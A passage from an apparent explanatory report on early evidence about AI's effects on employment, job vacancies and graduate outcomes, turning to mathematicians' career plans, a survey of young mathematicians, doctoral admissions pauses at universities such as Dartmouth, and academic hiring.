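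Mathematics has no price to vary, so an experiment would have to test the people who fund and hire mathematicians. Researchers could send grant panels identical proposals and tell only some of the panels that an AI model can already prove the main theorem. Or they could give hiring committees the same candidates' files, crediting the theorems to the candidate alone in some and to the candidate and an AI in others. Campante and co-authors have run a demand-side experiment of this general kind with newspaper readers. The panels' choices would show what they are paying for when they fund a mathematician, at least when the decision is hypothetical and the money isn't theirs.

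## Employment and vacancies in exposed occupations

Economists can't run large enough randomised experiments on employers, so they study what employers have done since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Payrolls, job advertisements and unemployment records show no general loss of jobs. They also show that employment among young Americans in exposed occupations has fallen behind that of other workers their age. Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused, partly because some of the weakness began before ChatGPT's release.

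### How difference-in-differences works

If employment of young programmers falls after ChatGPT comes out, AI may be the cause, but so may a weak economy. A weak economy would also hurt occupations that AI barely touches. Economists therefore subtract the change in a less exposed group from the change in an exposed one, a method they call difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the exposed group) − (change in the less exposed group)

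In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026 and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

The method assumes that without AI the two groups would have moved in parallel. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether the groups moved in parallel before ChatGPT's release by repeating the comparison for every month or quarter, which is called an event study. If the gap was already opening before the release, something else was contributing to it.

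A gap between groups can also overstate job losses. Suppose there are 100 young programmers and 100 young care workers, and 10 people who would have been programmers become care workers instead. The first group shrinks by 10%, the second grows by 10%, and the gap is 20 points, although nobody is out of work. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll data fell by only about 2%, so some of the 19% may come from moves of this kind.

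### The gap for young workers

The payroll data come from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same firms, which had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by GPT-4's task ratings. The 19% figure compares the two most exposed groups with the other three.

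The study found no sign of economy-wide displacement. Employment in the whole sample rose by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap for the youngest workers has kept widening, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

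This gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Workers left exposed jobs no more often than before, and among young workers the rate of leaving fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. Kaymak (2026) found a similar result in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Cleveland Fed paper. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations, especially among young workers, because job seekers there take longer to find a new job.

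How people use AI seems to matter too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those where they mostly work with it. In occupations where handing over was one standard deviation more common (roughly the distance from an average occupation to one ranked above five-sixths of the others), employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10% less. The figure was 4% at ages 26 to 30 and under 1% past 40. Working with Claude had no such association. This is their best evidence that AI plays a part, because a general slump in office work would not obviously be worse in occupations where people hand more tasks to Claude. But the evidence shares the weaknesses of Anthropic's labels, which describe how people phrase requests.

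Base pay hardly moved. In Autor and Thompson's model, pay rises when AI automates the easy tasks and falls when it automates the hard ones, so the two effects may be cancelling out. Pay may also be slow to adjust. ADP's base pay data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the highly paid exposed occupations.

### Why the totals look calm

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale measure how the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT's release to look for AI's effect on the whole workforce. They explained in an article for Brookings that large-scale automation should leave fewer people in the jobs most at risk. In 2025 they found that the mix had changed about as it did when the personal computer and the internet arrived, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). Their October 14, 2026 analysis found no connection between their measures of AI use and either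 employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The Yale result and the ADP result can both be right. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. These exposed young workers were less than 6% of the sample, so a 19% shortfall among them is about 1% of jobs, spread over three and a half years.

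Household surveys show a similar pattern. The Dallas Fed found that the employment share of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Fort Worth Inc. reported that if everyone accounting for this decline had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would be only about 0.1 percentage points higher. Measures of the whole labour market are therefore poor at detecting an effect on beginners, but they are good evidence against the claim that AI has already put many people out of work.

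### Job advertisements

Vacancies should react earlier than employment, because an employer can stop advertising jobs long before its workforce shrinks. Most researchers get vacancy data from Lightcast, a company that collects online job advertisements.

*Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Dodini and Smith, September 2026) compares more and less exposed occupations within the same industry in Texas, so that a slump in technology firms, for example, would not count as an effect of AI. It uses Anthropic's data to measure exposure. For each additional 10 percentage points of an occupation's tasks that AI could automate, vacancies fell by 5% relative to other occupations by the end of 2023 and by about 8% by early 2025. Ten points is a large difference, since the score for a medical records technician is nearly 5%. Firms that existed throughout the period cut vacancies about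 as much, so the fall doesn't come from new companies that need fewer people. Dodini and Smith estimate that AI lowered total online vacancies in Texas by 2.6% in 2025.

In *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), New York Fed economists used the same vacancy data and Anthropic's exposure measure for the whole country and reached a different conclusion. They found in an event study that vacancies in exposed occupations began to fall behind before 2022. The trend in this gap did not change after ChatGPT's release, and the gap stopped growing after 2023. Vacancies for junior and senior positions in these occupations fell in parallel.

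Dodini and Smith got similar results for the whole United States, so geography doesn't explain the disagreement. The choice of comparison may explain some of it, since only the Texas study compares occupations within an industry. But Dodini and Smith measure the change from the period before ChatGPT. If exposed occupations were already declining relative to others, part of the 8% change would have happened anyway.

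#### Companies exposed to agents

The New York Fed's series ends in 2025, when most people still used AI through a chat window. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) covers the period after agents spread. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 AI models, agents accounted for 8.5% of the text processed in September 2025 and 76.8% a year later.

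They inferred each company's exposure from its share price rather than by rating tasks. A company scored high if its shares tended to beat the market in weeks when agent use on OpenRouter grew fast. The scores seem to be meaningful, because high-scoring companies were more likely to mention AI agents in their official filings over the next six months.

Borri and colleagues then took 34.8 million vacancies posted by 1,784 listed companies and their subsidiaries. Their event was the release of Claude Code 2.0, a new version of Anthropic's programming agent, on September 29, 2025. Companies with higher scores had not been posting unusually many or few vacancies before that date. Afterwards they posted fewer in every month up to June 2026. The table shows how much lower vacancy growth was over six months for a company one standard deviation more exposed, after controls for industry, company characteristics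 and exposure to AI in general:

| Type of vacancy | Difference in growth | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All | −4.2% | yes |
| Non-senior | −4.5% | yes |
| Senior | −0.4% | no |
| Asking for 0 to 5 years' experience | −4.9% | yes |
| Asking for 6 or more years | +1.5% | no |

The estimate in the first row is equivalent to about 82 fewer vacancies out of 2,006 for an average company. Advertised wages did not fall, in line with the ADP data. There was little change in vacancies that asked applicants to use AI tools.

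This is the strongest evidence so far that agents reduce hiring of beginners, mainly because hiring at exposed and unexposed companies had moved together until the event. However, the exposure score is noisy because it is based on 26 weeks of share prices, and investors may favour companies that plan to cut staff for other reasons. When the analysis covered the whole period, the largest effect was in health companies, which is hard to explain by programming agents. The usual occupation scores also barely predicted which companies cut vacancies, so studies that define exposure by company may be measuring something different from studies that define it by occupation.

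#### What the advertisements ask for

Employers can also keep a job and change what it involves. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, had a language model list the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 and judge which AI could speed up. The advertised jobs' average exposure to AI rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered.

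They split the fall in average exposure into the part due to hiring for different jobs and the part due to changes in the jobs themselves. Suppose half of all vacancies are for analysts, with an exposure of 0.6, and half are for nurses, with an exposure of 0.2. The average is 0.40. Later, only 40% are for analysts, and their exposure has fallen to 0.5 because the advertisements list fewer tasks that AI can do. The new average is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, a fall of 0.08. The shift towards nurses alone would have lowered the average by 0.04, and the change in analyst jobs alone would have lowered it by 0.05. These add up to 0.01 more than the actual fall because the two changes overlap.

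In the real data, from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, shifts in hiring accounted for 52% of the fall, redesigned jobs for 39.5%, and the overlap between the two for the remaining 8.5%. Among senior vacancies, shifts in hiring accounted for 71%. For junior vacancies, employers changed both which jobs they offered and what those jobs involved. Beginners may therefore find fewer openings, and jobs with the same title may involve different work. Studies that give each occupation a fixed exposure score will miss this change in job content.

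Wang and colleagues have no comparison group, so they can't tell how much of this AI caused. Advertisements also show only how employers describe jobs. A firm that stops mentioning report-writing may have handed it to AI or just shortened its advertisements.

### Graduates, unemployment claims and Denmark

Frank and colleagues make the most detailed case against blaming ChatGPT. They used monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupation groups was claiming benefits. People in exposed groups normally claim much less often than construction workers, for example. That advantage began to shrink sharply in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some later quarters. After the release, their risk of claiming stabilised instead of getting worse.

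Unemployment insurance records mostly cover people who have lost a job, so they would barely reflect a hiring freeze for new graduates. Frank and colleagues therefore also studied more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. Classes that graduated from 2021 onwards were less likely than earlier ones to enter exposed jobs, and again the change began before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more material that AI can handle had shorter job searches, which is evidence against the view that AI has made such training worthless. The profile data leave out graduates who found no job within three years, so they may miss the people who were hit hardest.

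Fairlie and Wu (2026) report the most recent unemployment figures in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, up to August 2026 to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They found no significant rise relative to either older graduates or young people without degrees. Including the "sidelined unemployed", graduates who want a job but aren't actively looking, raised the rate by almost two points in general, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

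The result is reassuring about graduates as a whole, but it doesn't rule out the ADP gap. The average combines graduates heading for more and less exposed jobs, so a survey can miss a modest change in a small group. Unemployment figures also don't count a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but took a job in a shop. Census Bureau researchers found signs of this in *Graduating into Disruption* (2026). For the most AI-exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved to lower-paying sectors. The larger drop in earnings is consistent with many of them settling for worse jobs.

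High unemployment among new graduates also began before generative AI. Their unemployment rate reached 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, a Stanford research institute. But it has been consistently higher than the rate for all workers since 2018, according to Money's analysis of New York Fed data.

The latest evidence from Denmark is a stronger challenge, because it measures workers' AI use directly instead of inferring it from their occupations. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links large surveys of chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots, and workers said they benefited. But difference-in-differences estimates showed no effect on earnings or recorded hours, for individual workers or whole workplaces, and ruled out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. Workers did take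 on new tasks, such as checking AI's output, and some users moved to better-paid occupations.

A study that followed only existing employees would miss people who were never hired. The result for whole workplaces should reflect a large cut in hiring, but it can't reveal a small one. If young workers account for a tenth of a workplace's hours and their hours fall by 15%, total hours fall by only 1.5%. The result is also for two years after ChatGPT's release, in late 2024, before AI agents became common.

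### Rival explanations

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and they may have affected technology and finance most. Frank and colleagues found that the rise in benefit claims in exposed occupations closely followed the Federal Reserve's interest rate. After controlling for the rate, they found no significant additional effect in the period after ChatGPT's release.

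Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested interest rates in a different way, by comparing occupations that had reacted similarly to past rate changes. They did the same for remote work and education. The table gives the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, with confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors:

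| Held constant | Gap in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Scope for working from home | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

The interest-rate row isn't decisive, because its measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. It may not capture what happened to software firms in 2022. Interest rates could well explain how the trouble started, but timing is a better argument that they don't explain why it continued. Rates have since stabilised and come down, while the gap for young workers grew from 15% to 19% in the year to June 2026.

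Over-hiring during the pandemic is another possible explanation, but a correction should have stopped around the old level, and employment fell further. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall, complete by November 2022, reversed the boom. The remaining 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level. The result also changes little when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations or technology firms, where over-hiring was most notorious.

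Leaving those firms out also weakens the tax explanation. From 2022, American companies could no longer deduct the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they paid for it. Before the change, a start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on programmers had no taxable profit. If it can deduct only a tenth of that spending in the first year, it has a taxable profit of $900,000 even though it has spent the money, which discourages hiring. But the rule matters little to customer service centres, where the same pattern appears. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, and the gap kept growing.

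Remote work is harder to dismiss as a cause of the difficult job market for beginners. They may learn less at home, and firms may then prefer people who need no training. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was linked to remote work. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the Harvard economist David Deming isn't convinced that AI is to blame either. In the ADP data, however, controlling for remote work narrows the gap only slightly.

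Controlling for education changes the estimate most, and economists can interpret that in two ways. If the pandemic damaged the schooling of people who graduated in these years, or if there are too many graduates, exposed occupations would suffer because they employ graduates, and the smaller estimate of 8 or 9 points is better. If AI replaces what people learn at university, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect, and 18 points is closer. Economists can't tell from the data which interpretation is right.

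The ADP sample may also exaggerate the size of the change. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in ADP but only 2.2 in the Census Bureau's nationwide American Community Survey, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The 19% figure is therefore better evidence for the direction and timing of the change than for its national size. AI probably accounts for part of the change, and the case for this has strengthened since agents arrived, because the older explanations have weakened while the gap has grown.

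### Software, finance, law and research

Software provides the clearest results among expert occupations, but average pay is misleading there. Since autumn 2022, weekly pay has risen by 16.7% in computer systems design and 7.5% nationally, according to a Dallas Fed economist's analysis reported by The Dallas Express. The economist argued that simple automation would have lowered both pay and employment, and that AI is instead raising the value of experience.

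Average pay also rises when firms stop hiring beginners. If a firm has eight programmers earning $150,000 and two beginners earning $80,000, its average pay is $136,000. If the beginners leave and aren't replaced, the average rises about 10% to $150,000, though nobody has had a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than for older ones for a while, and they suspect a similar cause.

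According to Wang and colleagues, job advertisements in finance and insurance, professional services, and information contain the most tasks that AI can speed up. Unemployment risk in business and financial occupations, measured from benefit claims, rose after 2022, but Frank and colleagues date the start of the rise to before ChatGPT's release. They found the same early rise in legal occupations, where no AI tool of the time could have caused it.

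In the ADP analysis, GPT-4's ratings also put lawyers among the less exposed of the occupations that people can do from home. A fall in the hiring of young lawyers could therefore make the gap between more and less exposed occupations look smaller.

Data on researchers are even scarcer, and the evidence on economists is mostly anecdotal. EconoTimes reported that Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks about 10 people with AI could do much of the analysis that needed a staff of roughly 35 in his time. Casey Mulligan, a former economist at the council, said AI tools he built in two federal offices had helped increase demand for economists.

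The most-cited evidence on AI and young workers, the ADP study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, is weakest for highly trained workers. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have a degree, employment was falling, but the more exposed occupations did not do much worse than the less exposed ones. The clear difference by exposure came from occupations with few graduates, such as clerical work.

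### Why mathematicians don't appear

The ADP sample contains at most 5 million of roughly 155 million American jobs. If mathematicians were spread evenly, it would include about 65 of the country's 2,030. The actual number is probably lower, because half of mathematicians work for the federal government. Brynjolfsson and colleagues weight occupations by size, so their results would look the same if all 65 lost their jobs. They also study workers aged 22 to 25, who are too young to have finished a mathematician's training, since a typical new doctor of mathematics is 29.

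Other datasets have the same problem or a worse one. The 34.8 million vacancies all come from publicly traded companies, so they exclude universities. Frank and colleagues' benefit records group mathematicians with more than five million computing workers, and mathematicians make up about 0.04% of that group. The group's exposure score is an unweighted average over its occupations, so the perfect score for mathematicians counts as much as the score for software developers. Mathematics professors belong to the education group. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) lists education, health care and public administration among the sectors where the payroll sample and the national survey disagree most.

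The early-career pattern probably applies best to mathematicians in companies, whose employers resemble the ones in these studies. The finding most likely to carry over to universities is that employers adjust by hiring fewer beginners. A department can't easily dismiss a tenured professor, but it decides every year how many doctoral students and postdocs to take, so their numbers can change quickly. If postdocs stay three years, a department that cuts new appointments by 30% has 10% fewer postdocs after one year and 30% fewer after three.

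The usual explanation for the pattern fits mathematics less well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks, and complements the tacit knowledge that comes with experience, though the link between codified knowledge and slow hiring of young people is no longer significant once they control for education. Their index of codified knowledge includes mathematics, so doctoral students should be vulnerable and their advisers safe. But AI has gone well beyond textbook mathematics, and since May 2026 it has proved theorems that the most experienced mathematicians could not.

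Steady employment among senior mathematicians would be weaker evidence of continued demand for their work than steady employment among senior staff at a company. A firm that keeps its experienced programmers while cutting back on beginners presumably still finds them worth their salaries, but a university keeps its tenured professors whether or not AI has made their research less valuable.

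## Career plans, doctoral admissions and hiring in mathematics

Payroll records cover very few mathematicians, so the best early evidence comes from young mathematicians' career plans and from how many of them universities are willing to train and hire. Young mathematicians quickly became more pessimistic in the second half of 2026. Universities had already started cutting doctoral places, mostly to save money, and it is hard to tell how much AI has contributed to the cuts.

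### The MIT survey

Three doctoral students in mathematics at MIT wanted to write to their department about the problems AI was causing, so they drew up a small questionnaire to collect other students' views. It spread to nearly 60 institutions, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese account of the survey. 268 graduate students and postdocs, most of them in the United States, answered anonymously. The three students published the results on October 29.

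One question asked whether the probability of staying in academic mathematics after the doctorate or postdoc had risen or fallen "over the last couple of months". In *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026), Alberto Romero dates the start of that period to mid-July, when AI was beginning to solve famous problems every few weeks. The table combines his figures with those in Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026):

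| Subject | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 69.9% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track post | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI in research | 54.8% dislike it | 31% like it |

AI had led 81% to consider changing their career or academic plans. Only 8%, about 20 people, had decided to change, and 56% were undecided. If all three figures are shares of the whole sample, the remaining 17% considered a change but kept their plans.

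Many respondents use AI even though they dislike it. Of those who described how, 85% use it to search the literature, 68% to look for mistakes and 54% to prove specific results, while 13% have had it write complete proofs. More than 60% of users pay for a subscription themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on the top ChatGPT plan. DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear of publishing less than rivals. If so, much of the money is wasted from the students' point of view, because the number of posts doesn't grow when they all publish faster.

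AI has also made people more secretive. One respondent described a visitor whose hosts showed him a problem they had worked on for months, after everyone agreed not to use AI on it. A few days later he emailed them a complete AI-written proof. Others now avoid discussing unfinished work at conferences, or leave "future directions" out of their papers.

Some doctoral students said that when they asked their adviser a question, the adviser often told them to ask AI. Economists who model training worry about this loss of mentoring. Professors had also sent a few respondents AI-generated proofs to check, a task that Lean is taking over.

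Senior mathematicians often suggest that people will move into "proof digestion", turning a machine's proof into something others can understand and teach. More than half of the respondents said they would rather leave the profession if that were all that remained of research. Some doubted that any funder would pay large numbers of young people to do it, and expected AI to take it over too.

### Why the answers show mood

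The sample was not random. It consisted of people who received the questionnaire and cared enough to answer it, and people upset by AI are more likely to care. The three students themselves say the sample is not representative. It is also small. The United States awards about 2,000 doctorates a year in mathematics and statistics, and each student takes almost six years, so there must be roughly 12,000 doctoral students in those fields. Even if every respondent were one of them, the survey would have reached about 2%.

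How much this matters depends on how much more willing discouraged people were to answer. Let x be the true share of young mathematicians whose chance of staying has fallen, and suppose they were k times as likely to respond as everyone else. The share in the survey would then be:

observed share = kx / (kx + 1 − x)

If discouraged young mathematicians were twice as likely as others to answer the survey, the observed share of 69.9% would correspond to a true share of 54%. If they were three times as likely, the true share would be 44%. So discouragement is probably common even if the sample is badly skewed, but we can't tell from the survey whether it affects most young mathematicians.

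The question also records only the direction of the change. Suppose 100 people each had a 50% chance of staying, and then 70 lowered their estimate, 9 raised it and 21 left it alone. The survey result would be the same whether each revision was 5 points or 30, but the expected number who stay would fall from 50 to 47 in the first case and to 32 in the second.

Even a correct forecast of who will leave would mostly describe the supply of mathematicians, while universities decide the demand. Far more people already apply for tenure-track posts than universities can hire, so if a third of them gave up, universities could still fill every post and the remaining applicants would find it easier to get one.

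The 76.3% figure bears more directly on demand because it is a prediction about how hard posts will be to get. The respondents don't make hiring decisions, though they watch them closely. One explained the fear by saying that a university can pay $40,000 a year for a postdoc or buy a professor $2,000 worth of AI computing. The comparison works for a postdoc who only proves theorems, but it leaves out the teaching that many postdocs do. It also assumes that the university wants a fixed amount of research, which is the case in which cheap AI reduces employment most.

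Mathematicians' mood about AI has also changed so fast that any account of it soon goes out of date. In March 2026 a doctoral student could still write, in the blog post *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI*, that no AI had solved a major open problem that most mathematicians had heard of. Around the start of August, a reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students, and was surprised to find many of them optimistic (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*).

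On September 10, two days after the announcement of the Navier–Stokes result, the mathematician Ken Ono told students in an audience of some 150 at Berkeley, "You might be graduating into a profession that might not even exist," as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports. The audience was angry. Ono isn't a neutral forecaster, since he had left academia for Axiom Math, a start-up that promotes the idea of AI mathematicians. The MIT survey came out seven weeks after his talk and three weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and its questions might well get gloomier answers now.

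### Universities that stopped admitting students

Doctoral admissions are better evidence of demand than career plans, because a university that admits a student commits to paying them for years. Several universities have cut doctoral places since 2025. Mathematics was among the affected fields from early 2026, but the first cuts were mostly in other fields.

In January 2026 George Washington University told applicants to its doctoral programmes in mathematics, clinical psychology, anthropology, human paleobiology and political science that it would not review their applications for the coming autumn. A spokesperson blamed financial difficulties, according to an Inside Higher Ed story reposted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026). The university's president had asked its schools to prepare for budget cuts as applications from international students fell. Higher Ed Dive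 had earlier reported a hiring freeze there because of an "unsustainable compounding deficit".

The university was limiting its new commitments so that it could keep its promises to existing students, according to *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet Cover News (封面新闻). Its mathematics department has since announced that it will offer fully funded doctoral places again for autumn 2027. The university paused admissions before AI had solved any famous open problem, and is resuming them after AI has solved dozens. This timing fits a shortage of money much better than a loss of interest in human mathematicians.

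The best overall figure comes from a survey published in July by the Association of American Universities, a group of leading research universities. 封面新闻 reports that 55 of them admitted 15% fewer doctoral students across all fields for autumn 2026 than a year earlier. American universities make most of their doctoral offers in the winter and early spring, so most of these decisions also came before AI's big results in mathematics.

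The only figure for mathematics alone is a rough one. *Knowledge Collapse*, a June 2026 essay in Boston Review, mentions in passing that the United States had lost 200 mathematics PhDs in 2026 because of cuts to graduate programmes. That is about a tenth of the doctorates awarded in mathematics and statistics in 2024, or 15% of those in mathematics alone. The 15% matches the fall across all fields, which would mean that mathematics did no worse than average. But the essay's number may include statisticians, and the comparison is between places lost in one year and degrees awarded in another.

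### Dartmouth

封面新闻 reports that Dartmouth College decided after the summer of 2026 to admit no doctoral students in mathematics for 2027–28, and that its mathematicians learned of the decision on November 6. The programme usually takes seven to nine students a year. Some people had already applied, ahead of the December 15 deadline given on Dartmouth's admissions page, but the college will not read their applications.

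The official reason is that the college is reviewing the mathematics department and wants to reconsider how it spends money on graduate education. It has not said when the review will end or when admissions might resume. Current students keep their stipends, insurance and five years of funding. The department head told students he didn't expect the college to reverse the decision but hoped for constructive talks.

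Dartmouth is also trying to cut $50 million from its spending (D'Agostino, 2026, *It Is a Small Math Program*). A Dartmouth mathematics professor who asked not to be named told the newspaper China Science Daily that one doctorate costs the college at least $500,000 over five years. It isn't clear what that estimate includes. At $500,000 each, a cohort of seven to nine students would cost $3.5 million to $4.5 million over five years, or at most $0.9 million a year. That is under 2% of the savings target, if the target is annual. Cutting a cohort would save less than this, since Dartmouth's doctoral students teach courses that somebody else would have to take over.

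Money could still be the cause, because a college can reach $50 million by adding up many small savings. But the size of this one suggests that the college had a choice about where to save and that mathematics seemed expendable. The same professor mainly cited a fall in federal support for theoretical research and a change of strategy by the college's leaders. Their priorities now resemble the federal government's, emphasising interdisciplinary work and AI and its uses in other subjects. He also said that AI challenges the traditional doctorate, in which a student learns by posing and proving things alone, and that administrators want to know why they should keep such a programme as AI improves.

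This is one person's reading of his employer's motives, but it suggests another way AI can reduce demand for mathematicians. In the models so far, AI does mathematicians' work. At a university, AI is also a fashionable subject that competes with mathematics for money, and it would do so even if it couldn't prove theorems.

A one-year pause in doctoral admissions shrinks a small department for years. With five cohorts of eight, Dartmouth would have about 40 doctoral students. Skipping one cohort would leave it with about 32 for five years, and skipping a second would reduce that to about 24.

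### Funding cuts as the rival explanation

Mathematicians' career plans and the places available to them both got worse after the federal government changed its funding of science in early 2025, so AI is not the only possible cause. For *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in the biomedical sciences shortly after those changes. Barely half said they were likely to remain in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. The share likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 points, and satisfaction with having chosen a PhD fell by 16. These young scientists were reacting to a change in funding, so career plans can shift this much for reasons other than AI.

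The MIT figure of 69.9% counts everyone who became less likely to stay, while the biomedical survey measures the fall in the share of people who are likely to stay. The higher MIT figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean a larger shock. Suppose that out of 100 people, 22 go from being likely to stay to being unlikely to, and another 50 become slightly less likely to stay without crossing that line. A survey like the biomedical one would show a fall of 22 points, while the MIT question would show that 72% had become less likely to stay.

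The timing of the MIT survey suggests that AI was a cause of respondents' worry, because the question covered a period that began more than a year after the funding changes. But the questionnaire was about AI, which may have led people to blame AI for a worry that had several causes. Respondents also didn't separate AI from funding, since nearly 70% feared that money for basic mathematics was moving to private AI laboratories.

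Universities have also cut doctoral admissions in fields such as classics and history, where AI hasn't outperformed the leading researchers as it has in mathematics. In 2025, Brown administrators looking for budget cuts paused doctoral admissions in at least six humanities and social science departments, including classics and Egyptology (The Brown Daily Herald, *PhD admissions paused in at least six humanities, social science departments*, 2025). Most graduate programmes at Princeton planned to admit fewer students for 2026 because of uncertainty over its budget and research funding (Bonette, *Princeton’s Graduate School Will Extend Fewer Offers to Applicants*, 2025). At Georgetown, The Hoya reported cuts of about a quarter in chemistry and history and over a fifth in biology. Temple University will take no new doctoral students in nine liberal-arts programmes for 2027–28, the same year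 as Dartmouth's pause (The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, *Temple University Pauses Admissions to Its Doctoral Program in African American Studies*, 2026).

The loss of doctoral places through autumn 2026 therefore has mostly financial causes. The intake for autumn 2027 will be the first that can show an effect of AI's results in mathematics, which can be looked for with difference-in-differences, the method economists use on payrolls. If mathematics departments admitted 25% fewer students that year while other departments at the same universities admitted 10% fewer, mathematics would have 17% fewer places than if it had kept pace (0.75 / 0.90 ≈ 0.83).

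Laboratory sciences would be a particularly useful comparison. Research grants pay for many of their doctoral students, whereas in many mathematics programmes students earn much of their stipend by teaching introductory courses, as D'Agostino explains. Cuts in research funding should therefore hurt mathematics less. If mathematics fell further than the laboratory sciences, that would be good evidence that administrators had changed their minds about the subject, though it wouldn't show whether they thought AI could replace mathematicians or preferred to spend the money on AI.

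### Advertised posts and hiring

A count of advertised posts would be the most direct evidence of demand, but nobody seems to have published one for mathematics this autumn. The latest official figures on jobs for new doctoral graduates are for 2024. Universities advertise most academic posts in the autumn for a start the following year, and many departments will have requested this season's posts before the summer's results. The number of posts starting in 2028 will probably be the first to fully reflect the events of 2026.

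Universities also adjust slowly. According to *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, an essay on the website of Washington University's mathematics department, tenure and conservative hiring delay AI's effect, and a drop in graduate enrolment as students revise their career prospects may be five to seven years away. That forecast concerns students who decide not to apply. Enrolment fell sooner, in 2026, because universities offered fewer places. Undergraduate teaching should also sustain the number of academic posts for some years.

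AI may change which candidates get posts before it changes the number of posts. Committees have relied on theorems to tell strong candidates from weak ones, and AI makes that harder. Suppose half of the applicants are strong, and 80% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones have an impressive theorem in their file. A committee that sees such a theorem can be 80% sure that the candidate is strong. If AI raises those shares to 90% and 80%, the committee can be only 53% sure (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)), which is little better than the 50% it could assume without the theorem.

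In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that, because a language model can now produce a decent result within an hour, committees should stop treating papers alone as decisive and give more weight to talks, discussion, mentoring and collaborative work. According to DeepTech, the German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann has made a similar case. He said that until late August 2026 universities still hired and promoted people mainly for being the first to prove a theorem, and that clear explanation and opening up new directions should now count for more.

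A committee can sort several hundred applications by publication record in a few days, but it can hold a long mathematical conversation with perhaps a dozen candidates. If it chose those candidates by letters from well-known professors or by the name of their university, relying less on publications would favour people from famous departments, and an outsider could no longer stand out by proving a theorem. Young mathematicians meanwhile have little guidance on how they will be judged. More than half of the MIT respondents thought their department had responded inadequately to AI, and DeepTech says that most departments have no clear rules on how committees should judge work done with it.

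### The Harvard summit

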